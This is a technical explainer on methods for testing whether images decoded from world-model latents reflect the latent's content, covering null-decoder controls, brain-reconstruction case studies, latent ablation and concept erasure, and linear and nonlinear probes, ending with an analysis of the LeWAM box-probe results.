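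The rate at which null images pass a test is the denominator of the likelihood ratio, and a small control can't measure it precisely. If none of 100 null images passes, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. If real successes pass the test 90% of the time, the likelihood ratio would then be at least about 30, which is strong evidence but far from certainty.

### Four controls for four questions

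Training a decoder on shuffled latents shows what it can draw from its prior. Another control, which requires no retraining, is to give a decoder trained on correctly paired latents the latent of a different frame and check whether the picture gets worse. This tests whether that decoder's pictures follow the latent.

Zhang, Liang and Zhou (2026), in *Seeing Without Seeing*, a review of attempts to reconstruct imagined pictures from brain activity, keep these two controls apart. They propose a measure based on the second, which they call neural dependence. Applied to latents, it is:

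$$\Lambda = \text{score with the right latent} - \text{score with a wrong latent}$$

Both scores are averages over many trials, with the same random noise for the right and wrong inputs. Dividing $\Lambda$ by the first score's margin over chance gives the fraction of the success that depends on the right input. In the four-detail example, the decoded lamp matches the real one in 90.5% of images with either the right or the wrong latent, so none of its 40.5-point margin over 50% chance comes from the latent. Zhang and colleagues propose the measure and say that no one has yet validated it on independent data.

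An ideal stochastic decoder produces the same mix of images whether it is trained on shuffled latents or trained normally and then given random wrong latents. Half of the wrong latents encode "left" and half encode "right", just as in the training data. The results differ for a squared-error decoder. With a wrong latent, the normal decoder can produce a sharp block on the wrong side, while the null decoder, which was trained on shuffled latents, produces the average of the two images. The average error for the block is 0.5 with wrong latents and 0.25 with the null decoder. Subtracting the normal decoder's error with correct latents from its error with wrong latents therefore gives twice the variance that the latent explains.

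The third control exchanges latents only between similar frames. Zhang and colleagues point out that a system that recovers only an image's category will pass a test if the wrong inputs come from other categories. A test for finer detail has to take the wrong input from a different image in the same category. On Push-T, a researcher could exchange latents between frames with the block in nearly the same place but at different angles. If the decoded angle is no less accurate after the exchange, the decoder wasn't taking the angle from the latent.

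The table shows how often each detail matches the real frame in the four-detail example when the decoder is stochastic and ideal.

| Detail | Right latent | Null decoder, or any wrong latent | Wrong latent with the block on the same side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Shadow | 96% | 50% | 96% |
| Lamp | 90.5% | 90.5% | 90.5% |
| Floor | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The shadow shows why the restricted exchange is useful. An unrestricted exchange cuts the shadow's matches from 96% to 50%, so the latent contains information about the shadow. But exchanging latents between frames with the block on the same side changes nothing, so the latent contains no information about the shadow beyond what the block's side implies. Conditional probing leads to the same conclusion by giving the probe the block's side as a baseline.

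Zhang and colleagues note that even a loss of accuracy when latents are shuffled within a category doesn't confirm that every visible detail came from the latent. If swapping latents between similar Push-T frames makes the decoded angle wrong, the floor's colour could still come from the decoder. An unchanged score doesn't prove that the latent lacks the detail either, because a decoder that has learned to ignore its input would give the same result.

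### Why an untrained encoder isn't empty

The fourth control trains a decoder on latents from a randomly initialised encoder instead of the trained one. At the start of their paper, Bordes and colleagues decode a photograph of the Earth from the latents of a randomly initialised ResNet-50 and of two trained versions. The latents of a random encoder still carry information about the input, so this control is not a null decoder.

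In the one-number model from earlier, a latent with a random starting weight of $w = 0.3$ already identifies the floor colour perfectly, and only $w = 0$ would leave it with no information. A large random network also usually produces different outputs for different images. It mixes its inputs in a fixed, arbitrary way, and a decoder can learn to undo some of that mixing.

*Task-guided cross-subject latent alignment* (Papathanasiou, Achterberg and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference between untrained and shuffled features. Its model converts brain activity from different people into a common latent of 32 numbers. To connect people who had looked at different training photographs, the model was trained to reconstruct, from each person's latent, the features that a trained ResNet-50 computed from the photograph that person was viewing.

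The test compared one person's latent for a photograph with another person's latents for 128 photographs and selected the closest. The match was correct if both latents belonged to the same photograph. The test was repeated after training the model with features from an untrained ResNet-50, and again after shuffling the trained network's features among the photographs.

| Features used in training | Correct photograph found | Category clustering score |
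|---|---|---|
| Trained ResNet-50 | 46.2% | 0.34 |
| Untrained ResNet-50 | 6.6% | 0.056 |
| Trained ResNet-50, shuffled | 1.0% | 0.018 |

Guessing at random would identify the right photograph 0.8% of the time, or once in 128 tries. The shuffled version is close to chance, but the untrained one succeeds about eight times as often. The clustering score, which measures how well the latents group photographs by category, would not have shown this difference because it is near zero for both controls. The untrained version's random features lacked useful category structure but still helped identify particular photographs.

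This experiment matched latents between people and didn't decode images, so 6.6% isn't an estimate of how much an image decoder could recover from random features. But it shows that an untrained encoder's latents can contain information. Comparing a trained encoder with an untrained one can show how much training added. If a decoder trained on the untrained encoder's latents also draws the Push-T block in the right place, the block's position in pictures decoded from the trained encoder isn't evidence that the encoder learned anything about blocks.

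The shuffled control's latents also contained some information. They formed eight separate clusters, one for each person, because another part of the training objective still required the model to reconstruct each person's own brain activity. Shuffling removed only the link between that activity and the features of the photographs.

### Convincing pictures from scrambled brain activity

Research that uses brain scans to reconstruct what people see provides detailed evidence of what a generator can produce from uninformative input. Most reconstruction systems have two stages. A translator, often a linear regression, converts brain activity into image features, and a generator turns the features into a picture.

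*Spurious reconstruction from brain activity* (Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues, 2024) re-examined two systems that use text-to-image diffusion models, StableDiffusionReconstruction and Brain-Diffuser, and compared them with iCNN, an older system that adjusts an image until its features match those translated from brain activity. The comparison used one person's brain scans from each of two datasets. The Natural Scenes Dataset has up to 30,000 brain responses per person to everyday photographs. Deeprecon has about 8,000, and its test images are either photographs from categories absent from training or artificial images such as simple shapes.

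In one test, they scrambled the brain activity. The test data form a table with a row for each photograph and a column for each voxel (a small volume of the brain). They shuffled each column independently, so each voxel kept its usual range of values but no row corresponded to any photograph. They then ran the scrambled activity through the trained StableDiffusionReconstruction system, generated five images for each photograph and kept the one most similar to that photograph, as the system's original study had done.

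The selected images were still convincing, both when only the visual features came from scrambled activity and when the text features, which describe the scene's content, did too.

These results show that the system can produce a convincing match without a signal, but not how often. The paper presents selected examples without a success rate, and the matches were partly due to choosing the best of five outputs by comparing them with the correct image. The test fed scrambled input to a normally trained system, so it is closer to the control with wrong latents than to a null decoder. Because the columns were shuffled separately, the input may not have resembled any real brain response, whereas a latent taken from another frame is still a normal latent.

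Shirakawa and colleagues found that text features for the Natural Scenes images fell into about 40 clusters, many of which a single word such as "giraffe" or "tennis" could describe. The training and test images shared these clusters, and for many test images the training set contained a photograph with a very similar layout, which made a match easier. On Deeprecon, the two diffusion systems still drew realistic pictures, but much less accurate ones. The systems also turned simple geometric shapes into realistic scenes. iCNN produced recognisable reconstructions from both data sets.

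### When the predictions become too similar

Shirakawa and colleagues attribute part of this failure to "output dimension collapse", in which the translator's predictions stay within a small part of the feature space. For a linear regression, the reason is visible in the algebra. Every predicted feature vector is a weighted sum of the feature vectors $y_i$ from training:

$$\hat y = \sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i\, y_i$$

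Brain activity determines only the weights $m_i$. If the training vectors lie in a few clusters, the predictions tend to stay near those clusters, even when the input is noise. The generator then turns each prediction into a plausible image of, for example, a giraffe or a tennis match.

The formula alone doesn't guarantee this. Zhang and colleagues observe that weighted sums can reach the whole feature space if there are enough different training vectors. In practice, regression methods that penalise large weights favour the directions in which the training features vary most, so the predictions may still occupy only a few dimensions.

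To test the effect of clustering, Shirakawa and colleagues held out one cluster at a time. For example, they trained the translator without any skiing photographs, then gave it brain activity from someone looking at skiing. The predictions often moved towards other clusters, and accuracy in identifying the correct cluster was frequently 0%. A control trained on the same number of photographs, including skiing, did much better, so the smaller training set wasn't the cause.

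Simulated data suggested that training on more clusters could remedy this. The regression never identified a new cluster when trained on only a few, but when the same number of training examples was spread over many clusters, it identified new ones as well as familiar ones. The number of clusters needed grew roughly in line with the number of feature dimensions, so the training data had to cover the dimensions but didn't have to include every combination.

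Zhang and colleagues suggest measuring the loss of variety with an effective number of dimensions:

$$r_{\text{eff}} = \frac{(\mathrm{tr}\,C)^2}{\mathrm{tr}(C^2)}$$

Here $C$ is the covariance matrix of a set of latents, and $\mathrm{tr}$ is the sum of the matrix's diagonal entries. $r_{\text{eff}}$ is 10 if the latents vary equally in ten independent directions, and close to 1 if nearly all the variation is in one direction. A researcher could compare $r_{\text{eff}}$ for predicted latents with $r_{\text{eff}}$ for the encoded latents of the frames that followed. A much lower value for the predictions would suggest that they are converging on a few typical scenes, but wouldn't prove it, because world-model predictors aren't usually linear.

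### Giving the generator the true features

A reconstruction can also be bad because the generator can't produce the image even from the correct features. To check for this, Shirakawa and colleagues gave the generator the true image's features instead of features translated from brain activity. This positive control shows the best result the generator could give if the translator made no mistakes.

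The diffusion systems produced images with similar content to the originals but noticeably different appearances. iCNN's images were much closer to the originals. In Brain-Diffuser, one set of visual features alone was enough to recover an image closely. Images made from CLIP features, which come from a network trained to match images with captions, deviated significantly. Translating the CLIP features accurately would therefore not have been enough to recover the original image with this generator.

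For a world model, a null decoder gives the lower limit for a detail's accuracy, and the re-encoded frame in the three-row comparison gives the upper limit. When the two limits are close, the decoder can't show whether the latent contains the detail.

### Picking out the true frame

Realism is a weak test because a null decoder, trained on shuffled or uninformative latents, can also produce realistic images. Kamitani and Shirakawa give a likelihood ratio of about 90 for picking the true image from 100 candidates, compared with 1.06 for realism. The higher ratio assumes that a system with no information about the image would succeed only 1% of the time, and running a null decoder on the same task tests that assumption.

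The number of candidates matters, but so does their similarity. Suppose a test set has $k$ equally common categories and a system recovers the category but nothing else. When the system has to choose between the true image and one other, Shirakawa and colleagues calculate its accuracy as:

$$\mathrm{Acc} = \frac{1}{k}\cdot 0.5 + \left(1 - \frac{1}{k}\right)q$$

Here $q$ is the system's accuracy when the other image belongs to a different category. If $q = 1$, overall accuracy is 75% with two categories and 95% with ten, even though the system can't tell apart any two images in the same category.

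The four-detail example has two such categories, "left" and "right". Matching a picture decoded from its latent to the true frame would succeed 75% of the time against one random alternative. Against 99, it would succeed only 2% of the time, since about half of the candidates have the block on the correct side. The success rate with an empty latent would be 1%. The likelihood ratio for a success is therefore 2 rather than 90, as expected from one bit of information about the block.

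Shirakawa and colleagues also ran a much harder test, checking whether the features predicted from brain activity were closer to those of the true test image than to those of any of the 8,859 training images. For CLIP features, this happened in nearly 0% of cases, while some features used by iCNN did moderately well. This shows that the CLIP predictions rarely contained enough information to distinguish the test image from similar training images. They may still have contained some information about it, since chance is only about 0.01% and a result near zero could be above that.

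The choice of measure can inflate the result. Kamitani and Shirakawa describe a case in which images reconstructed from CLIP features looked substantially different from their targets. Comparing the images by CLIP features as well identified the correct target in about 75% of pairwise comparisons, but comparing them by pixels was close to chance. Re-encoding a decoded frame and finding the nearest real frame is circular in the same way.

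Human judges avoid that circularity, but they may prefer whichever image looks more realistic. Zhang and colleagues describe a test that controls for this. People see the true image and two reconstructions from the same system, one made from the correct brain activity and the other from activity for a different image. The same generator produces both reconstructions, so its general realism gives neither an advantage.

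Zhang and colleagues compiled published results from tests of this kind. People chose correctly 80.1% of the time for Brain-Diffuser and 49.6% for StableDiffusionReconstruction, where chance was 50%. The test therefore distinguished between two systems that can both draw realistic scenes. It doesn't show how much detail Brain-Diffuser recovered, because a general idea of the image's category may have been enough to reject many of the alternatives.

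### Applying the lesson to world models

Like a brain-reconstruction system, a world model passes a limited description of a scene to a decoder with a strong prior. A predictor that keeps producing a few familiar scenes could cause the same problem as the collapsed translator.

But brain scans are noisy and researchers can collect only a limited number, whereas an encoder can produce latents for every frame of a large data set. Encoded latents can also be much more informative than brain scans. Maes and colleagues recovered the Push-T block's position and angle almost perfectly from theirs. The failures of brain reconstruction therefore don't imply that decoded world-model images are mostly invented. There is more reason to doubt predicted latents, because errors can build up during the rollout.

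The decoders also have different priors. The diffusion systems in the brain studies were trained on huge collections of varied images, while many world-model decoders are trained only on frames from one environment. A decoder with this narrower prior is unlikely to turn a T-shaped block into an object absent from its training frames. But if the walls never move and the lamp is nearly always lit, it can reproduce most of a frame correctly without using the latent.

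Simulators give world-model researchers some practical advantages. They can stage frames with unlit lamps or unusual shadows, run thousands of tests with latents from other episodes, and replay the planned actions to obtain a true future frame. When several outcomes are possible, though, a decoded prediction may fail to identify the frame that followed and still show a valid alternative. For example, it may show a block tipping when the block slid but could have done either.

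Unlike static photographs, rollouts also need a control that decodes the last observed latent in place of the predicted one. This is a stricter test than substituting a latent from another episode, which tests whether the prediction contains anything specific to this episode, because much of that information could have carried over from the last observed frame. If the block hasn't moved since that frame, both decoded images will show it in the right place, so only frames in which it has moved can show whether the predictor added anything.

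## Removing part of the latent and decoding again

Ablation can narrow down which part of the latent a detail depends on, whereas giving the decoder the wrong latent shows only whether the detail depends on the latent at all. A researcher removes or replaces some of the latent's numbers, decodes the result and checks which details change.

Suppose the latent in the four-detail example stores the floor's colour as well as the block's side, as two numbers $(b, f)$. Here $b$ is −1 for left and +1 for right, and $f$ is −1 for grey and +1 for brown. The table shows how often an ideal stochastic decoder's details match the real frame when one of these numbers comes from a randomly chosen frame instead.

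| Detail | Complete latent | $b$ from another frame | $f$ from another frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Shadow | 96% | 50% | 96% |
| Lamp | 90.5% | 90.5% | 90.5% |
| Floor | 100% | 100% | 50% |

The latent has no separate number for the shadow, but replacing $b$ makes the shadow match only half the time. The shadow still falls opposite the drawn block in 98% of images, so the decoder must be placing it according to $b$.

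The number $b$ might still hold extra information about the shadow, for example by being slightly different in frames where the shadow is on the unusual side. Exchanging $b$ only between frames with the block on the same side, as in the earlier test with whole latents, would reveal this.

### What to put in place of the removed numbers

The simplest ablation sets the chosen numbers to zero, but zero may be a value the decoder has never received. Suppose the encoder uses a number $b$ to represent the block's position, with 4 for "left" and 6 for "right", and a linear decoder draws the block on the right with strength $(b-4)/2$ and on the left with strength $(6-b)/2$. Setting $b$ to zero gives a strength of −2 on the right and 3 on the left. The picture then has a dark patch on the right and an overly bright block on the left, whatever the real frame showed.

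Replacing $b$ with its mean, 5, gives a half-strength block on each side, which correctly suggests that the block's position is missing. But no real frame has a latent of 5 either, and a nonlinear decoder might draw a sharp block on one side.

In LeWorldModel, SIGReg centres the latents on zero during training, so setting one number to zero is almost the same as replacing it with its mean. But zeroing many numbers at once still produces an unusual vector. If the 192 numbers follow the target distribution exactly, a latent has a length of about 13.9, and lengths vary by only about 0.7. Zeroing half of the numbers shortens it to about 9.8, far outside the range on which the decoder trained.

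Taking the numbers from another frame avoids this problem because each value is realistic, but the combination of values may not be. If the latent stores the block and the shadow separately, replacing only the block's number puts both on the same side in half of the ablated latents, compared with 2% of real frames.

Bordes and colleagues tried both zeroing and swapping on a photograph of a dog wearing clothes. They encoded the photograph with a self-supervised network, found the images with the most similar latents, and identified the dimensions that were most often non-zero across these neighbours. Only one dog in the group wore clothes, so these dimensions were more likely to describe the dog and the background than the clothing.

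When they set these dimensions to zero, RCDM drew a variety of clothes but no dog, and the original background disappeared too. When they instead filled the dimensions with values from a photograph of a different, unclothed dog, RCDM drew that dog wearing various clothes.

The swap is more convincing than the zeroing. Zeroing could have removed the dog by producing a latent that RCDM handled badly, but that wouldn't explain why one particular dog appeared after the swap.

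The clothes varied between images, so the remaining dimensions apparently specified that there was clothing but not which garment. If the garment stays the same across several decodings of the intact latent, the removed dimensions probably specified it.

A useful control would be to zero the same number of randomly chosen non-zero dimensions. If the dog disappeared then too, we would learn little from the experiment about the common dimensions in particular.

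### Erasing a direction

Often a detail isn't confined to a group of dimensions that can be removed. The angle of the Push-T block, for example, is probably spread across many of the 192 numbers in LeWorldModel's latent. Concept erasure removes directions in the latent space instead of individual numbers. It requires labels for the detail, which a simulator can supply.

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative nullspace projection. They train a linear classifier to predict the property from the vectors, then remove the component along the classifier's weight vector $w$:

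$$z' = z - \frac{w \cdot z}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\,w$$

This classifier can no longer distinguish the vectors, but a new one often can, because several directions may each contain part of the information. They therefore repeat the procedure until no linear classifier does better than guessing. They ran 35 rounds to remove gender information from word vectors. On a LeWorldModel latent, 35 rounds would remove 35 of the 192 directions, which might also remove details other than the intended one. *Shielded Representations* (2023) adds that every projection shortens the vectors, so many rounds can also make them unlike those the decoder was trained on.

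A single projection may be enough. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) compared the 35 rounds with mean projection, which removes only the direction between the average vectors of the two groups. Mean projection worked about as well against linear classifiers and changed fewer of the words' nearest neighbours.

*LEACE* (2023) explains why one step can be enough. It proves that no linear classifier can do better than a constant guess if and only if every group has the same mean vector. Its method makes the means equal with the smallest possible average squared change:

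$$r(z) = z - W^{+} P\, W (z - \mu)$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean latent. The matrix $W$ rescales the latents so that they vary equally in all directions, $P$ picks out the direction that separates the groups after rescaling, and $W^{+}$ reverses the rescaling. The guarantee applies to the data used to calculate these matrices, so a researcher should check it on new frames.

The choice of method can matter a lot, as a small example shows. Suppose the latent stores the block's side $b$ and the floor $f$ as $(b+f,\ f)$, and a linear decoder trained on these latents recovers $b$ by subtracting the second number from the first. The researcher wants to erase $b$ and keep $f$.

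| Method | Erased latent | What the original decoder draws |
|---|---|---|
| Nullspace projection, one round | $(f+b/2,\ f+b/2)$ | Block at half strength on each side, floor in a distorted colour |
| Nullspace projection, two rounds | $(0,\ 0)$ | Block at half strength on each side, floor halfway between grey and brown |
| Mean projection | $(0,\ f)$ | Sharp block on the left if the floor is brown, on the right if it is grey |
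| LEACE | $(f,\ f)$ | Block at half strength on each side, floor in the correct colour |

After one round of nullspace projection, a linear classifier can still identify the block's side in 75% of frames. The second round removes this information but also destroys the floor.

Mean projection completely erases the block's side from the latent, but every decoded picture still contains a sharp block because the erased latent happens to match the latent of a real scene. The decoded blocks match the real ones only half the time, but someone who looked only at the pictures, without making this comparison, would conclude that the erasure had failed. LEACE removes only $b$.

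### Keeping the decoder or training a new one

Decoding the ablated latents with the original decoder tests whether that decoder relies on the removed part. Training a new decoder on the ablated latents tests whether the information survives elsewhere in the latent, and it can give a very different result.

Suppose the latent stores the block's side and the shadow's side as separate numbers, $(b, s)$, and the researcher replaces $b$ with its value from a random frame. The original decoder draws the block wherever the new $b$ indicates, so it puts the block on the correct side 50% of the time. A new decoder trained on these altered latents learns to ignore $b$ and draw the block opposite the shadow, where it nearly always is, and gets the block right in 96% of images. The original decoder used only $b$ to place the block, but the altered latent still contains most of the information about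 the block's side in $s$.

Ablation can also miss a detail that the latent stores more than once. If the latent stores the block's side twice and the decoder reads only one copy, ablating the other doesn't change the picture, even though the ablated number identified the side perfectly. If the decoder averages the two copies, setting one to its mean leaves the block at 75% strength on the correct side and 25% on the other. A nonlinear decoder could turn this into a normal block, hiding the effect of the ablation. An unchanged picture is therefore weak evidence that the removed part lacked the detail.

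Training a new decoder only on ablated latents also avoids the problem of unfamiliar latents. A fair comparison requires another decoder trained on intact latents for the same number of steps, and a null decoder for the lower limit.

If the original and new decoders both fail to draw the block, but the decoder trained on intact latents draws it well, the removed part was probably the only usable source of information about which side the block is on.

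### Traces that survive linear erasure

Linear erasure can leave information that a nonlinear decoder can still recover. After Ravfogel and colleagues erased a property so that a linear classifier could only guess it, a small neural network still identified it with 85% accuracy. A new image decoder, which is usually a much larger network, could also recover such information.

The block and its shadow show how this can happen. Let $s$ be −1 when the shadow is on the left and +1 when it is on the right. Using LEACE to erase the shadow from $(b, s)$ leaves a single informative number:

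$$r = b + 0.96\,s$$

| Scene | $r$ |
|---|---|
| Block left, shadow right | −0.04 |
| Block right, shadow left | +0.04 |
| Block left, shadow left | −1.96 |
| Block right, shadow right | +1.96 |

The average of $r$ is zero for both shadow positions, so a linear classifier learns nothing about the shadow from $r$. But each scene has its own value of $r$, so a sufficiently flexible new decoder could draw both the shadow and the block correctly every time. In a real latent, noise would probably hide the difference between −0.04 and +0.04, but not the unusual scenes.

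The original decoder gives the opposite impression, that erasing the shadow also erased the block. If the decoder is linear, it draws the shadow at half strength on each side, as intended, but in 98% of frames it also draws the block at 52% strength on the correct side and 48% on the other. This happens because the shadow and the block nearly always occur together.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that this conflict is unavoidable for two associated properties with two values each. If one property remains linearly readable, erasure can't hide the other from linear classifiers both across the whole data set and within each group. In the example, the shadow's position is hidden overall, but among frames with the block on the left, the values −0.04 and −1.96 easily distinguish the shadow's two positions.

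They tested LEACE on 85 pairs of attributes in face photographs, using four image encoders, and found that information remained within groups for all four. Their alternative makes the means equal within each group. If it were applied to the shadow, the block's side would still be readable from the latent, and the shadow could be inferred only from that side. This erasure is usually more useful for attributing details in a picture, because it removes what the latent stores about the shadow without removing the block.

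### Decoding one part of a latent at a time

A researcher can also train a decoder on one part of the latent and see how much of the scene it reconstructs. Esser, Haux and Ommer (2019) did this in *Unsupervised Robust Disentangling of Latent Characteristics for Image Synthesis*, with a model that represents pose and appearance separately. One encoder computes the pose from the image to be reconstructed, another computes the appearance from a different image of the same subject, and a decoder combines the two.

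This arrangement doesn't stop the pose part from storing appearance as well. To prevent this, they trained a classifier to detect any dependence between the two parts and used its gradients to train the pose encoder to reduce that dependence. A second classifier measured the same dependence but sent no gradients to the encoder.

In one version of the model, the first classifier indicated that the parts were independent, while the second found a strong dependence. A decoder trained separately on the pose part alone drew the subject's full appearance, which confirmed the dependence. The encoder had learned to make the parts look independent to the first classifier without removing the appearance information from the pose part. A test of what a latent contains is therefore more trustworthy if it had no influence on the latent, as is the case for a post-hoc decoder.

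Swapping poses between photographs of pedestrians exposed the same fault. A person-recognition network scored how well the generated images preserved the intended person's appearance (higher is better). The faulty version scored 34.8 on ordinary reconstructions but only 6.6 when the pose came from someone else. The full method scored 30.2 and 25.4, respectively.

*H-JEPA* makes a similar comparison within a world model whose latents form a hierarchy, with each level predicting further ahead than the one below. A small network computes each higher-level latent from a single latent at the level below, so a higher level can lose information about the frame but can't add any. The researchers froze the model and trained a separate decoder for each level.

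One test environment has four rooms, a red dot that the model controls and a blue dot that moves independently. In pictures decoded from one frame at the lowest three levels, the red dot remains visible while the blue one fades. The blue dot jumps to a random place about every 35 steps. A prediction covers 5 steps at the lowest level and 40 at the fourth, with an average of 0.14 and 1.14 jumps respectively, so the blue dot's position is much less useful for prediction at the higher levels.

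All the decoders have the same design, and the one for the lowest level draws the blue dot clearly, so the decoder alone probably doesn't cause the fading. Probes on many frames show the same loss. On Push-T and a cube-moving task, where the details change at similar speeds, the second level retains nearly everything the first does.

In a maze with a four-legged robot, the higher-level latents preserve the robot's position, but the pose of its legs becomes less distinct. In the lowest-level latent, 128 of the 384 numbers come from sensors in the robot's body, including its joints, so a sharp leg in the decoded picture may depend on these sensors rather than the camera. Replacing the 128 numbers with those from another frame would test this.

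A detail that fades at higher levels may still matter to the task, because H-JEPA's training favours predictable details. On videos of real robots in many different rooms, the background was easier to predict than the robot's arm. Planning failed completely until the researchers added a loss that required the robot's actions to be recoverable from the latents.

The same tests would suit a world model whose latent has one part for task-relevant content and another for everything else. If a decoder trained only on the task part draws the distracting blue dot in the right place, the task part still contains information about that dot. If replacing only the other part moves the controlled red dot in the original decoder's image, that decoder has been getting the red dot's position from the part meant for irrelevant content.

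## Checking the picture against direct probes

Even a decoder that receives only one part of a latent draws a whole picture, and its prior fills in whatever that part leaves open. A probe outputs a single quantity, so it has no picture to complete. Comparing the two works best in a simulator, where the true value is available:

1. Choose a quantity, such as the angle of the Push-T block, and record its true value from the simulator.
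2. Measure the same quantity in the decoded picture.
3. Read it from the latent with a probe.
4. Compare both readings with the true value, over many frames that neither the decoder nor the probe trained on.

Researchers should separately check the measurement they take from the picture. A small network that measures the block's angle to within 2° on real frames may do much worse on blurred pictures, or return the most common angle. Researchers should report the network's error on real frames. They should also count the pictures in which the block is too faint to measure, because leaving them out would make the decoder look better than it is.

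### Fitting and scoring a probe

Researchers often fit linear probes with ridge regression:

$$\min_{w,\,c}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(y_i - w\cdot z_i - c\right)^2 + \lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$$

For each of the $N$ training frames, $y_i$ is the true value and $z_i$ is the latent. We fit the weights $w$ and constant $c$ to keep the squared error small. The penalty $\lambda$ limits the size of the weights, because large weights would let the probe fit accidental patterns in the training frames.

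The usual score is R-squared, calculated on frames held out from the fit:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{mean squared error}}{\text{variance of the true values}}$$

An $R^2$ of 1 means the probe predicts every value exactly, 0 means it does no better than always guessing the average, and a negative value means it does worse.

Accuracy doesn't include this comparison with the base rate. In the four-detail example, a probe that always outputs "lit" is right about the lamp in 95% of frames. Its $R^2$ is −0.05, because always predicting the average, 0.95, gives a slightly smaller squared error.

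The choice of penalty can change the score considerably. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, probed an untrained image network for 12 object positions in cartoon scenes. The average $R^2$ was 0.33 with a fixed penalty and 0.66 with one chosen by cross-validation, which tests each candidate value on training data held back from the fit.

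Some papers also report the correlation $r$, which ignores errors of scale and offset. For the pusher's location on Push-T, Maes and colleagues report correlations of 0.977 for a linear probe on DINO-WM's latents and 0.974 for one on LeWorldModel's, but mean squared errors of 1.888 and 0.052. The other results in their table imply that the true values have a variance of about 1, so the DINO-WM probe has an $R^2$ of roughly −0.9 despite its high correlation.

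The type of probe matters too. This table shows how much of the variation in the Push-T block's angle each probe leaves unexplained, based on the errors that Maes and colleagues report and again taking the variance as 1. PLDM is another world model that learns from images without reconstructing them.

| World model | Linear probe | Small neural network |
|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM | 5% | 1% |
| PLDM | 45% | 6% |
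| LeWorldModel | 19% | 2% |

Someone who used only the linear probe would conclude that PLDM's latent lacks almost half of the information about the angle, but the small network recovers most of it. Angles can be awkward for linear probes because 359° and 1° are almost the same pose but very different numbers. Predicting the angle's sine and cosine instead avoids this jump.

### Drawn or not, readable or not

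For each detail, the picture may be right or wrong, and the probe may succeed or fail. The picture should count as right only if it shows the detail correctly more often than the base rate, so the test frames should include some unlit lamps and unusual shadows.

| | The probe reads the detail | The probe can't read the detail |
|---|---|---|
| **The picture shows it correctly** | The latent contains information about it, either stored or implied by another detail | The decoder drew a common value or copied it from another input, or the probe is too weak |
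| **The picture shows it wrongly or not at all** | The decoder is too weak, or it handles this kind of latent badly | The latent lacks the detail, or both the probe and the decoder are too weak |

When the probe and the decoder both recover a detail, the latent almost certainly contains some information about it. The decoder may still have got the detail in its image from somewhere else, such as an earlier frame.

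If the picture is right but the probe fails, the first possibility to rule out is that the decoder is drawing a common value, such as the lit lamp, by default. If the picture is also right in frames with uncommon values, the information must be reaching the decoder somehow, and a more flexible probe may find it in the latent.

If a probe can recover a detail from the latent but the decoded image lacks it, the decoder usually left it out. Omitting a small object adds little to the decoder's training loss, but missing that object adds a lot to the loss of a probe trained only on it.

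If neither the probe nor the decoder recovers a detail, the latent may lack it. The evidence for this is stronger if the same probe and decoder recover the detail from another model's latents, since that shows they can do so when a latent contains it in a suitable form.

If the probe and the picture for a predicted latent agree with each other but not with the simulator's true value, the dynamics model probably made the error. The same result would also appear if the probe and the decoder had both learned the same misleading correlation.

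### The misplaced boxes in LeWAM

*Diffusion-Steering-Based MPC with a JEPA World Action Model*, by a team at NVIDIA, includes a case where the picture and the probe give different results. The paper's model, LeWAM, encodes each frame as 384 numbers. It learns to predict the robot's actions and to predict latents both forwards and backwards in time. Its training doesn't involve reconstructing images.

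One of its tasks, Lift, uses 200 recordings of people controlling a simulated robot arm to pick up a cube. The researchers replayed these recordings with two grey boxes added to every scene. The boxes are larger than the cube and wobble, but they have no effect on the robot or the cube, so a model that keeps only what matters for the task should ignore them.

After training LeWAM, the researchers froze it and trained a deterministic decoder on its latents. They then gave the model three real frames and the recorded actions, and decoded the next five predicted latents. In the decoded images, the boxes are sometimes missing and sometimes in the wrong place. The paper suggests that the decoder hallucinated the misplaced boxes.

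To support the view that LeWAM ignores the boxes, the researchers fitted ridge-regression probes to its latents and those of three comparison models, then scored the probes on held-out recordings. The first column of numbers covers the robot's hand, its gripper and the cube.

| Model | $R^2$ for the robot and cube | $R^2$ for the boxes | Correlation for the boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| RecWAM, trained with reconstruction | 0.56 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
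| Dreamer, trained with reconstruction | 0.46 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| LeWorldModel | 0.26 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| LeWAM | 0.42 | 0.00 | 0.16 |

The high scores for RecWAM and Dreamer are a positive control, showing that the boxes' positions can be determined from the frames and that a linear probe can recover them from some latents. LeWAM's score of 0.00 ± 0.05 therefore looks like strong evidence that the box positions in its decoded images come from the decoder rather than the latent.

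However, the paper replaces negative $R^2$ values with zero, which hides some detail. LeWAM's mean squared error for the boxes is 1.20, on a scale where the true values have a variance of about 1. Without the replacement, its $R^2$ would be about −0.2, so this probe does worse than always guessing the average position.

A negative $R^2$ and a positive correlation are compatible. If the true values have a variance of 1, and the probe's predictions have the correct average and a standard deviation of $s$, then:

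$$\text{mean squared error} = 1 + s^2 - 2rs$$

With $r = 0.16$, the error is 1.20 when $s$ is about 0.63. The probe's predictions vary much more than such a weak correlation justifies, which suggests that it overfitted its training frames. Shrinking the predictions to $s = 0.16$ would lower the error to 0.97 and raise $R^2$ to about 0.03. So the latent may linearly encode around 3% of the variation in the boxes' positions, on average.

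The trace may be real, since LeWorldModel's correlation on the same task is only 0.01, and on a second task, Can, the correlations are 0.20 for LeWAM and 0.02 for LeWorldModel. It could also be indirect. If the wobble started the same way in every recording, a latent that encoded the robot's progress through the task would also partly predict where the boxes were.

The latent could also record one coordinate much better than the others, which the average would not show. If the average covered four coordinates, a correlation of 0.64 for one and zero for the other three would produce the same 0.16. Separate scores for each coordinate would show whether this is the case.

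A larger gap in the argument is that all these probes are linear. The PLDM result shows that a linear probe can miss much of what a small neural network recovers, so LeWAM's latent could contain the box positions in a form that no linear probe can extract.

The decoder is nonlinear, and because the boxes cover more pixels than the cube, training should have pushed it to learn where they were. Its failure to place them correctly makes it less likely that the latent contains a hidden nonlinear record of their positions, though a better decoder might have found one.

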